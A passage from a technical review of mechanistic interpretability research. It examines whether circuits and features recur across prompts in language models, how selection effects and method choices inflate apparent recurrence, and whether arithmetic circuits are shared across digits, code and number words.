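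The researchers then tested whether circuits transfer between variants of the same task. They changed the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, for example by adding a third person to an indirect-object prompt or replacing names with letters. Each comparison paired two variants. A transfer failed if one variant's circuit did worse on the other variant than the other's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. Across 136 comparisons in three models, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in seven.

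The failure rate varied by task. Circuits transferred both ways in all nine comparisons for sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, but in only three of the 21 for indirect objects. Some failures may be small, because the criterion was sampling noise, but others were not. In entity binding, the Qwen2.5-7B circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

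Such failures suggest that the model does something different when the format changes. But the evidence is indirect, because the circuits depend on a fixed cutoff and on a corrupted prompt for each variant. When transfer works in only one direction, the circuit for the harder variant may also contain everything the easier one needs, as a circuit for adding three numbers might also add two. In that case the model is reusing a mechanism and extending it.

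The researchers grouped prompts by their connection scores before looking for circuits, so that they could separate mixed circuits without knowing the variants in advance. In all seven comparisons where neither circuit had transferred, this mostly put the two variants into different groups. Where at least one circuit had transferred, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random groups. The approach is useful for finding large differences within a dataset but less reliable for subtle ones.

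### When the circuit works for the wrong reason

Earlier work on indirect object identification found much more reuse. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) began with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had published for GPT-2 Small in 2023. In Wang and colleagues' account, the model finds all the names, removes any that appear more than once, and outputs the one that remains.

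Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which this procedure should fail. In one, John and Mary go to a store, then come the words "Mary was happy", and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so removing duplicated names leaves no name to output. Another version mentions Mary a third time.

GPT-2 still gave Mary a higher logit than John in about 89% of prompts where both names occurred twice. Surprisingly, the published circuit alone did even better than the full model. The table gives the logit of Mary minus that of John, averaged over 200 prompts of each type.

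| Prompt | Full model | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the published circuit's success to S2 Hacking, a side effect of the test. S2 is the second mention of the subject, here the second "John". To test a circuit in isolation, researchers replace everything on other paths with an average value. Only John was repeated in the original prompts, so the published circuit included a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect duplicates, but no such path from a second "Mary".

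On the new prompts, the test therefore hides the fact that Mary is also repeated. The heads mark only John as a duplicate, later heads steer attention away from him, and the circuit outputs Mary. In the full model, one of these later heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The circuit's high score on the new prompts is thus an artifact of the analysis, not evidence that GPT-2 solves them this way.

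The researchers then repeated the search for important heads on the new prompts and found the same 26 as before. The extra mentions of Mary added only ten connections to the original 110 in one circuit and 20 in the other, so the overlap in connections was 92% and 85%. These extended circuits came closer to the full model's behaviour, including its weaker preference for Mary.

This is reasonable evidence that GPT-2 reuses the same heads, but only across a narrow change of template, since the new prompts keep most of the original wording and add one or two short sentences. The count of shared heads also doesn't measure the signals they receive, which is where Franco and colleagues found the largest differences. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 did better when Mary's name came first, and that one head in layer 2 responded mostly to whichever name came first. Their results are compatible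 with Franco and colleagues' split by name order, in which much the same heads process different information.

### Stable circuits and accurate answers

If a model handled each template separately, we might expect it to do well on some and badly on others. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this by comparing circuits with accuracy. For each connection e, Sun estimated its average importance on a group of prompts,

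c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures performance. Instead of keeping only the top connections, Sun ranked all of them and calculated the correlation between the rankings for two groups. A high correlation means that much the same connections matter in both. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, though it still can't show whether different connections perform the same operation.

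Sun studied addition in Gemma-2-2B by dividing sums into 64 groups according to how many digits each number had, from one to eight. Linking groups with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, including one for sums of two equally long numbers and another for sums in which the first number was longer. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 groups formed a single family, so the connections that matter for addition are related across all the groups.

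Gemma generally did better at adding two numbers when the longer one came first, in some cases by more than 20%. This gap doesn't depend on any method for finding circuits, so it is more direct evidence that the arrangement of a prompt affects how well the model adds. It doesn't show that the model uses two procedures, because a single procedure could also work better on one arrangement.

Sun found a similar problem in Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on true-or-false expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" cannot change its value, but it changed the circuits and lowered accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the value. The circuits differed here too, but accuracy stayed about the same. Because the circuits changed in both cases, one has to know whether the change in format should matter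 for the task to predict whether accuracy would fall.

Stability correlates with accuracy, but Sun describes the causal connection as only potential. In a final experiment, two larger models judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Asking them to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and the similarity of their circuits across random parts of the dataset. The models may have reused the same steps more consistently, but if the instructions and worked examples added identical text to every prompt, the template alone could have made the circuits more alike.

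## Selection effects in prompts, features and methods

A model can use the same feature on different prompts because the prompts share an answer, a number or a template. Recurrence can also come from the analysis, because researchers decide which prompts to study, which features to keep and how to search for circuits. These decisions can also hide recurrence by making one mechanism look like several.

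### How many features recur by chance

If a researcher looks at enough features, some of them will be active on most of the prompts by coincidence. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each active on a random 20% of prompts. The researcher runs five unrelated prompts and looks for features that are active on at least four. For any one feature, the probability of this is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067

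where the first term covers exactly four prompts and the second covers all five. The researcher should therefore expect to find about 67 such features, even though the prompts have nothing in common. If each feature is active on only 5% of prompts, the expected number is 0.3.

A feature can be active on 20% of prompts even though only a tiny share of features is active on any one token, because a prompt contains many tokens. For example, a feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens will be active somewhere in about 18% of 20-token prompts. Some features are also much more common than others, and the common ones produce most of the coincidences. If 2,500 of the 10,000 features are active on 20% of prompts and the rest on none, the average rate is still 5%, but the expected number of recurring features rises from 0.3 to about 17.

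Coincidences become far more likely if the researcher chooses the prompts after seeing the results. With ten prompts and a rate of 20%, about 1,200 of the 10,000 features would be active on at least four. For any one of these features, the researcher could pick five prompts on which it recurs and report only those.

Features are not independent, so researchers need a baseline from real text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an informal check of this kind. Researchers at the company had found that translations of the same text activate many of the same features, and then noticed that the overlap increased with the length of the text. This could happen for trivial reasons. Suppose the overlap counts every feature that is active anywhere in a text. A feature active on 1% of tokens would be active in 18% of 20-token texts and 63% of 100-token texts. If p is that share of texts,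 the overlap expected by chance is p / (2 − p), which would rise from 0.10 to 0.46. Weak, spurious activations or features for position in the text could also contribute. A more interesting possibility is that the model represents the meaning more fully as it processes more text.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences, which are about as long on average. The last sentences overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Features for late positions in a text should have raised the overlap of last sentences in unrelated paragraphs too, so this result counts against that explanation. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. The comparison also measures only which features are active, and active features may have no effect on the output.

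### Prompts with correct answers and clear graphs

Researchers often analyse only the prompts that a model answers correctly, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks. This can make a feature seem to recur more often than it does. Suppose, for example, that a feature is active on half of all prompts, and that the model is right 90% of the time when the feature is active and 30% of the time when it is not. The model then answers correctly with the feature active on 45% of all prompts, and correctly without it on 15%. The feature is therefore active on 75% of the prompts that the researchers keep, compared with 50% of all prompts.

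Selecting clear graphs is more of a concern, because clarity depends partly on what the researcher already knows. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph is presumably easier to understand if it contains features familiar from other graphs, so familiar features may be over-represented in that quarter. We don't know how large this effect is. The other graphs might contain the same features in a less readable arrangement, or different features.

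Automation gives researchers many more graphs to choose from. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and used ratings from a language model to select ten for human review. They found two of the ten interesting. In one, the snippet described a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". The graph contained features for rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, and treat such graphs as sources of hypotheses. We cannot estimate how often the model does this from two examples selected from 1,000.

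Patel and colleagues also built graphs for 100 questions about capitals, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and reported the outcome for every question. Their method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. This is much better evidence of a common pattern, at least for this kind of question, because the researchers did not choose the graphs for their clarity.

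### Pruning, and two outputs in one graph

The threshold for pruning an attribution graph also affects which features seem to recur. Patel and colleagues' graphs had roughly 40 to 80 nodes with a strict threshold, and about 585 with a looser one on different prompts. Suppose a model uses a feature on five prompts, and the feature has an independent 80% chance of surviving pruning each time. It will appear in all five graphs only about 33% of the time, so a researcher who requires it in every graph will probably miss it.

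A criterion can also be too loose. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, made single-fact edits to Gemma-2-2B, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compared the attribution graphs before and after each edit. They wanted to find features that appeared or disappeared, but across 500 edits, 94.4% of nodes in the post-edit graphs counted as having appeared. They then measured activation changes on control prompts about unedited facts and kept only nodes whose activations changed more than those of 99% of the control nodes, which reduced the share to 14.0%.

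When researchers compare two possible outputs of one prompt, much of the overlap in features is automatic. The model has run only once, so the same features are active for both outputs. The standard method also prunes the graph by influence on all the likely outputs together, weighted by their probabilities, so both outputs share a single list of surviving features.

The outputs also share most of their upstream features because later features pass on influence from the same sources. Along paths with one intermediate feature f, the influence of an upstream feature u on an output o is

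I(u→o) = Σ_f s(u→f) · s(f→o)

where s(u→f) is the share of f's input that comes from u, and s(f→o) is the share of o's input that comes from f. One of the prompts in Patel and colleagues says that a film won the Academy Award for Best, and the likely next words are different award categories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for animation gets 60% of its input from an "Academy Award" feature and 40% from a feature for the film's title, while a feature for documentaries gets 70% and 30%. If each output depends only on its own late feature, the two outputs have no late features in common, yet they share every upstream feature. This overlap is not evidence that the model would use those features on another prompt.

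### Labels and scores that favour recurrence

Researchers usually label features after seeing the prompt and the answer, which can make different features look like the same one. In the method Patel and colleagues propose, a language model describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into named groups. When sorting, it also receives the original prompt and the three most likely outputs, and it may merge groups that are equivalent in the context of that prompt.

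To test the groups, a language model was given a description of a whole group and asked which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded about 83% of the time for groups the method made from the 100 most influential features, 67% for groups made by people, and 22% for random groups. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so a description written after the fact can partly fit even an arbitrary group.

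The labels are still far better than random ones. As expected, suppressing the groups for intermediate states and countries made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. But groups with the same label in two graphs may contain different features. On arithmetic prompts, the researchers found that their labels were too coarse to capture the known internal structure. If one graph contains a lookup-table feature for 6 + 9, another contains one for 7 + 8, and both features go into a group called "addition", the group recurs across the graphs even though neither feature does.

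Some scores select for recurrence directly. Friedman and Song released a tool that combines a feature's scores over m phrasings of the same fact. If Φ_i(p) is the score of feature i on phrasing p, the combined score is

M_i = ((1/m) Σ_p Φ_i(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = ½, this gives a score called BREADTH, which rewards features that recur across phrasings. With ρ = 2, it gives PEAK, which rewards features that change strongly on any one phrasing. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others. Both average 1, but the first has the higher BREADTH score (1 versus 0.25) and the second has the higher PEAK score (2 versus 1), so the ranking depends on ρ.

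BREADTH may be a sensible way to find features connected with a fact rather than with one wording of it, but Friedman and Song did not evaluate the tool. A researcher who ranks features this way cannot use recurrence among the top features as evidence of reuse. Selecting features on some phrasings and measuring their recurrence on others would be more informative.

Friedman and Song also use recurrence as a reason to discount a feature. One feature ranked among the top 15 in 12 of 25 edits, and the texts that activated it suggested no clear meaning. It appeared at the token position and in the range of layers where their editing method makes its changes, so it probably reflects the editing procedure. Another feature recurred in only four edits, but all four were about France or French, so its recurrence tracks the subject matter.

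### Features that depend on the dictionary

Which features can recur depends partly on the dictionary, the set of features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across training runs. A feature that recurs across prompts in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another dictionary for the same language model. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

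Larger dictionaries often split a general feature into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. A feature for numbers ending in 6 might become separate features for prices ending in 6 and years ending in 6. A researcher who compares an invoice with a timeline would then find no common feature, even if the model represents the last digit the same way in both. A small dictionary can do the opposite and combine things that the model represents separately into one feature.

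Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature has taken over its role. For example, a feature for "ends in 6" might be active on 26 and 46 but not on 36, because the dictionary also has a feature for 36 that encodes the last digit. Training encourages this because it penalises active features, and using one feature for 36 incurs a smaller penalty than using two. The general feature would then seem to be missing from sums that include 36, although the last digit is still represented.

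Splitting also makes interventions on single features harder to interpret. Friedman and Song note that changing one feature rarely has much effect on the answer's logit, because several features often share a concept. If ablating a recurring feature has little effect, the other features that share its concept may serve the same function.

### Features in randomised networks

Dictionaries can contain recurring, easily described features even when the underlying network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.

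For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe them. They then tested whether it could use each description to recognise the tokens on which the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomised models, especially for larger models. In a separate control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

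This control suggests why randomised models did so well. A random network still represents a given token consistently, and its layers can preserve some of the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can then find a feature for a particular token, and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Features in later layers tended to cover a wider range of tokens in trained models, but mostly remained tied to one or a few in randomised models.

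A feature for the token "36" could therefore have a clear description and recur on every prompt that contains 36 without any learned computation. This possibility weakens arguments that rely on a feature's description and where it is active, but it does not explain the results of interventions such as the one on the *Polymer* citation, because a network with random weights does not date citations correctly.

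### Many valid circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may also meet the usual standards for explaining a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence fits only one explanation. They trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a".

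The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a separate test, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, checking the matches with interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

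Many of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a few dispensable connections, so there are fewer than 85 substantially different explanations. But the two algorithms do differ substantially, and the interventions did not rule out either one.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. It fell when a network had to compute several functions (up to four) at once. Language models are much larger than these networks but also have many more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to language models, but argue that someone would have to show that it doesn't.

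If a prompt has several equally good circuits, whether the same units recur across prompts depends partly on the search method. A method biased toward certain units will keep returning them, even if others would work as well. Small differences between prompts may also cause a sensitive method to return different units each time, although the model is doing the same thing.

### Structural differences without functional ones

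In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of the second problem in language models. They varied how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt had, in order, five tokens, a target token, ten other tokens, and the first five again. The model had to copy the target as the next token, which doesn't require knowing what the words mean.

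The researchers used four bands of token frequency, each with 703 lowercase words and the same distribution of word lengths. A control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training text. They ran these five conditions on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three independent samples of words per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

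The circuits were found with ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which tests the connections between components one at a time. For each connection, ACDC patches in the activation from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated ones. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out of the circuit.

The table's first two columns give the average overlap between circuits. The third gives the share of the full circuit's accuracy that remains with only the strict core, which consists of the connections that appear in all five conditions. For connections found in only one condition, the last column compares how much adding them to the core helps in other conditions with how much it helps in their own.

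| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by strict core | Benefit in other conditions relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits for different frequency bands clearly differ in structure, but circuits for new samples from the same band differ almost as much, so most of the variation cannot come from frequency. The connections found in only one condition are not specialised for that condition. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the strict core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and 73.3 points in the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by only about one point.

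The strict core performs poorly in the largest model mainly because it excludes any connection missing from even one condition. A looser core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all the models above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant pathways and that ACDC keeps different ones each time.

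Recurrence was informative in this experiment. Between 57% and 82% of the connections in the strict core appeared in all three samples, compared with 1% to 2% of those found in only one condition. The core also contained a high proportion of the known copying heads. Heads that mostly attended to the start of the text were less common there, although Li and Subramani found one such head in the circuits for all six of their tasks.

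The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the strict core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. A very incomplete core can therefore seem almost perfect, and researchers who count only shared heads may overestimate how much of a circuit recurs.

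### How far the circuits are interchangeable

To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated whether to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt or recall one from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

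In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Connections specific to one rule also gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when the separation is this clear, but the researchers designed the task to produce that separation. A pretrained model might have subtler differences that the tests would miss.

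A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Connections specific to one frequency band were 94% to 99% as beneficial in other bands, and only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for the band on which the researchers had found the circuit.

Whole circuits in the copying task were less interchangeable than their added connections. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with less common words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on less common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for less common words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. This is plausible, but it also means the smaller circuits leave out something needed for less common words.

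The researchers also exchanged activations between bands at the final token. Models above 70 million parameters then gave the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. However, in most of these models the exchange worked best close to the last layer, where the activation probably already represents the word to be copied. The result is therefore better evidence that the bands represent the answer the same way than that they compute it the same way.

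The main transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily miss smaller ones. The analysis made one decision about each connection for all token positions, so two bands could use a connection at different positions without appearing different. It also did not examine features within components, so it could miss a head that carried different information for rare and common words, as the copying head in GPT-2 did for the two orders of names.

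Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that different circuits for a task are interchangeable. He studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and varied several settings at once, including the scoring method, the type of ablation and the measure of performance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was only 0.04, and the most common results differed in whether the important connections were mainly in early or late layers.

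Mahale also checked whether the circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which here corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, was only 0.015. We would expect interchangeable circuits to make many of the same mistakes.

Part of the disagreement comes from very small circuits. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and these were right about 51% of the time. They barely perform the task, so we should not expect them to agree about individual prompts. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits, some of which were right about 95% of the time.

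Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and mostly used one method, with a threshold chosen to keep circuits reasonably accurate, while Mahale changed the method. Circuits may be largely interchangeable across word frequencies but not across methods.

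## Arithmetic in digits, words and code: shared calculation or shared answer

Arithmetic is useful for testing these explanations against each other because researchers can write the same sum in several ways. For example, 36 + 59 can appear as digits, a line of Python or a story about apples. If the same neurons matter in all three, the model may have one mechanism for adding. But the answer is 95 each time, so the model might instead add in three different ways and share only the neurons that help it write "95".

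### A bag of heuristics

Later studies build on *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced simple arithmetic to individual neurons. They gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from prompts with other answers. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last token. MLP blocks in the middle and late layers then raised the logit of the answer. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last token, from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

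Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of the model's performance. Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and promotes numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic, because the neuron's activity depends on both operands (the numbers in the problem) and it promotes matching results. An indirect heuristic depends on a property of one operand, such as whether the first number is even, and often provides information for later neurons.

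Several neurons together determine the answer. In a simplified example, one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers with a 5 in the tens place. The number 158 gains 3, while 168, 155 and 258 gain 2 each. The model can pick out 158 by adding up rough rules, without any step that resembles subtraction on paper. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

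To label a neuron, the researchers compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that fitted a given pattern, and required an overlap of 60%. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Ablating all the neurons with one label lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The researchers chose patterns that people can recognise, so the labels may miss other patterns.

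The neurons recur only partly across operations, since roughly 45% of those important for each operation were important for that operation alone. All the prompts used digits and symbols, so the results cannot show whether the same neurons matter for sums written in words.

### Neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied that question in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote each problem as a symbolic expression, as Python code and as a word problem. In all three formats, the model had to answer with a single-token numeral.

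For each format and operation, the study used 100 problems that the model had solved to rank the neurons in each layer from 16 onwards. Attribution patching picked 2,000 candidates per layer, and activation patching then measured each candidate's effect exactly. The shared circuit is the set of neurons near the top of the ranking in all three formats. For addition in Llama 3 8B, it has 784 neurons, far more than chance would produce. Three random selections of 200 neurons per layer would be expected to share fewer than one neuron in total across the sixteen layers.

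They tested the shared neurons in two ways. In the keep-only test, they replaced all the late-layer MLP neurons except the shared ones with their average activations. For addition and subtraction, the model came close to its normal performance when the shared neurons were selected from the top 100 to 500 or so per layer in each format. In the knockout test, they replaced only the shared neurons, and performance fell quickly. With random sets of the same size, performance was much worse in the keep-only test and fell only a little in the knockout test.

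Naganna and colleagues tested problems that the model solves in one format but not in another, such as a sum it gets right in code but wrong in symbols. They reran the failed prompt and replaced the shared neurons' activations at the last token with those from the successful run. Patching about 50 neurons per layer from each ranking corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from a word problem, but the results varied more when they came from code. Patching the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

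Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses one shared circuit across formats, and that most of these failures come from differences in that circuit's activation state.

### What the patch may carry

The transfer experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than the 97% suggests, because the patch may deliver a finished answer. It covers every layer from 16 to the end. In Llama 3 8B, probes for each format could read the answer more than half the time from layer 19, and over 90% of the time by layer 29. Thirteen of the sixteen patched layers therefore come at or after the point where the successful run has largely settled its answer. Both prompts also contain the same problem, so the successful run's answer is also correct for the failed prompt.

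Suppose the model had separate circuits for adding in code and adding in symbols, and both passed their results to the same output neurons. Copying those neurons' activations from a solved code prompt would still make the model write 95 on the failed symbolic prompt. Copying the activations of random neurons would still correct almost nothing, because those neurons don't promote 95. We would therefore expect the high repair rate whether the two formats share the calculation or only the output neurons.

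Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons separately in each format, using the patterns from the earlier study, and the table adds up their counts for addition in Llama 3 8B. The labels show that many of these neurons are closely tied to results.

| What the pattern concerns | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | 1,813 | 1,823 | 1,759 |
| One operand | 406 | 334 | 489 |
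| Both operands | 85 | 101 | 105 |

These are counts of labels, and one neuron can have several. In symbols, labels about the result outnumber labels about a single operand by more than four to one. However, a neuron with a result label may still help calculate the result. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the sum lies between 90 and 100 could compute this from the operands 36 and 59, or it could respond to a 95 that earlier layers have already produced. The labels are based on which problems activate the neuron and which numbers it promotes, and these would be the same in both cases.

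A donor with different numbers would help show what the patched neurons carry. Naganna and colleagues describe this control, which they call mismatched donors, but their account of the results compares only matched donors and random neurons. Suppose the failed prompt is 36 + 59 and the donor is 27 + 15. If the patched model answered 42, the neurons would be carrying something specific to the donor's sum. If it answered 95, the patch would have put the neurons into a state in which they could add the target's own numbers. That result would be much better support for the conclusion about activation states.

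Even an answer of 42 would not show whether the patch carried a finished 42 or the information needed to calculate it. Patching only layers 16 to 18, before a linear probe can easily read the answer, would be more informative. A high repair rate there would be harder to explain as a copied answer, though the answer might already be present in a form the probe misses.

The keep-only test is better evidence of shared calculation because it uses no donor. The shared neurons receive their activations from the prompt itself, and the other late neurons are fixed at their averages, so they cannot carry information about this particular sum. If each format needed its own neurons in layers 16 to 18 to reach the answer, removing them should have impaired the model. But the test leaves all attention heads and all earlier layers intact, and these could compute part of the answer differently in each format.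 A high score also does not guarantee a correct answer, because the test measures the ratio of the correct answer's logit to the highest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and the highest logit is 20, for a wrong answer, the score is still 0.95.

The researchers also have no direct evidence that the model's failures come from using the same circuit badly. They found the shared neurons using only problems that the model had solved, and did not trace which neurons it relied on when it failed.

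The neurons' labels partly agree across formats. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. Exact agreement is a strict criterion because a neuron can have several labels. The average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats was much higher, at 0.75, but some of that comes from labels that many neurons have. For multiplication, shuffling the labels among the neurons still gave an overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the real labels. The gap was wider for addition, with 0.32 for shuffled labels and 0.70 for real ones.

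### When the answer is also in words

Changing how a model has to write its answer can reduce the effect of a shared answer. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models from six families the same 2,000 problems in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, joined by plus or minus signs. Each model first saw one worked example in the same format, and the researchers scored all the tokens of the answer, so the models presumably answered in number words when the question used them.

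To find the important neurons, the researchers compared each problem with a version that had the plus and minus signs swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. Since both versions contain the same numbers, the effect of a neuron that responds only to the numbers mostly cancels out. The researchers measured the model's preference between its own answers to the two versions, even when these were wrong. This avoids searching for a circuit that produces correct answers in formats where the model rarely gives them.

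For each model, the numeric circuit is the top 1% of MLP neurons on problems in digits, measured at the last token of the prompt. de Varda and colleagues calculated each problem's loading on this circuit by summing the attribution-patching estimates for the circuit's neurons. They scaled the model's preference to 1 on the original problem and 0 on the version with the signs reversed, so a loading of 0.6 means patching the whole circuit should restore about 60% of the preference, if the linear estimate is right.

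| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Correlation of loading with correctness, median over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit are also in the numeric one. For Italian, the share is about an eighth. Both overlaps are well above the 0.005 expected by chance, but most of each circuit is not shared. The measure may also miss some sharing because it covers only the last token of the prompt, and a model that writes "sixty-six" could work out the final six after writing "sixty".

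These overlaps are harder to explain by shared answer tokens than those in the Llama study, because a neuron that only promotes the token "66" does not help the model write "sesenta y seis". The circuits may still share the value of the answer, for example through a neuron for results in the sixties whose output later layers turn into a numeral or a word. In that case, the model could have calculated the result differently in each format.

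Answers to problems with low loading were almost always wrong, while answers to those with high loading were right more often, but not reliably. This suggests that the numeric circuit, or something that goes along with it, is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. Difficulty could also explain part of the correlation between loading and correctness. Half the problems need a carry and half have three numbers, and easier problems might be both more often correct and more alike across formats.

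The researchers checked the linear estimate by patching the numeric circuit directly. When the patch restored more of the model's preference, the model was more likely to have solved the problem written in words. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and stronger than for random neurons. The patch shows that these neurons affect the preference on each problem, but the link between the size of that effect and correctness is a correlation.

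In a further check on Llama 3.1 8B, using samples with the same accuracy in every format, loading on the circuit from any format predicted correctness in any other. Circuits from word formats predicted correctness somewhat better in other word formats (0.30 to 0.53) than in digits (0.26 to 0.28). We would expect this difference if the circuits included some components for reading or writing number words as well as some for arithmetic.

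Simpler measures can also predict correctness. On Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness each explained in a statistical model that included both and three other predictors.

| Format | Loading on numeric circuit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
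| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

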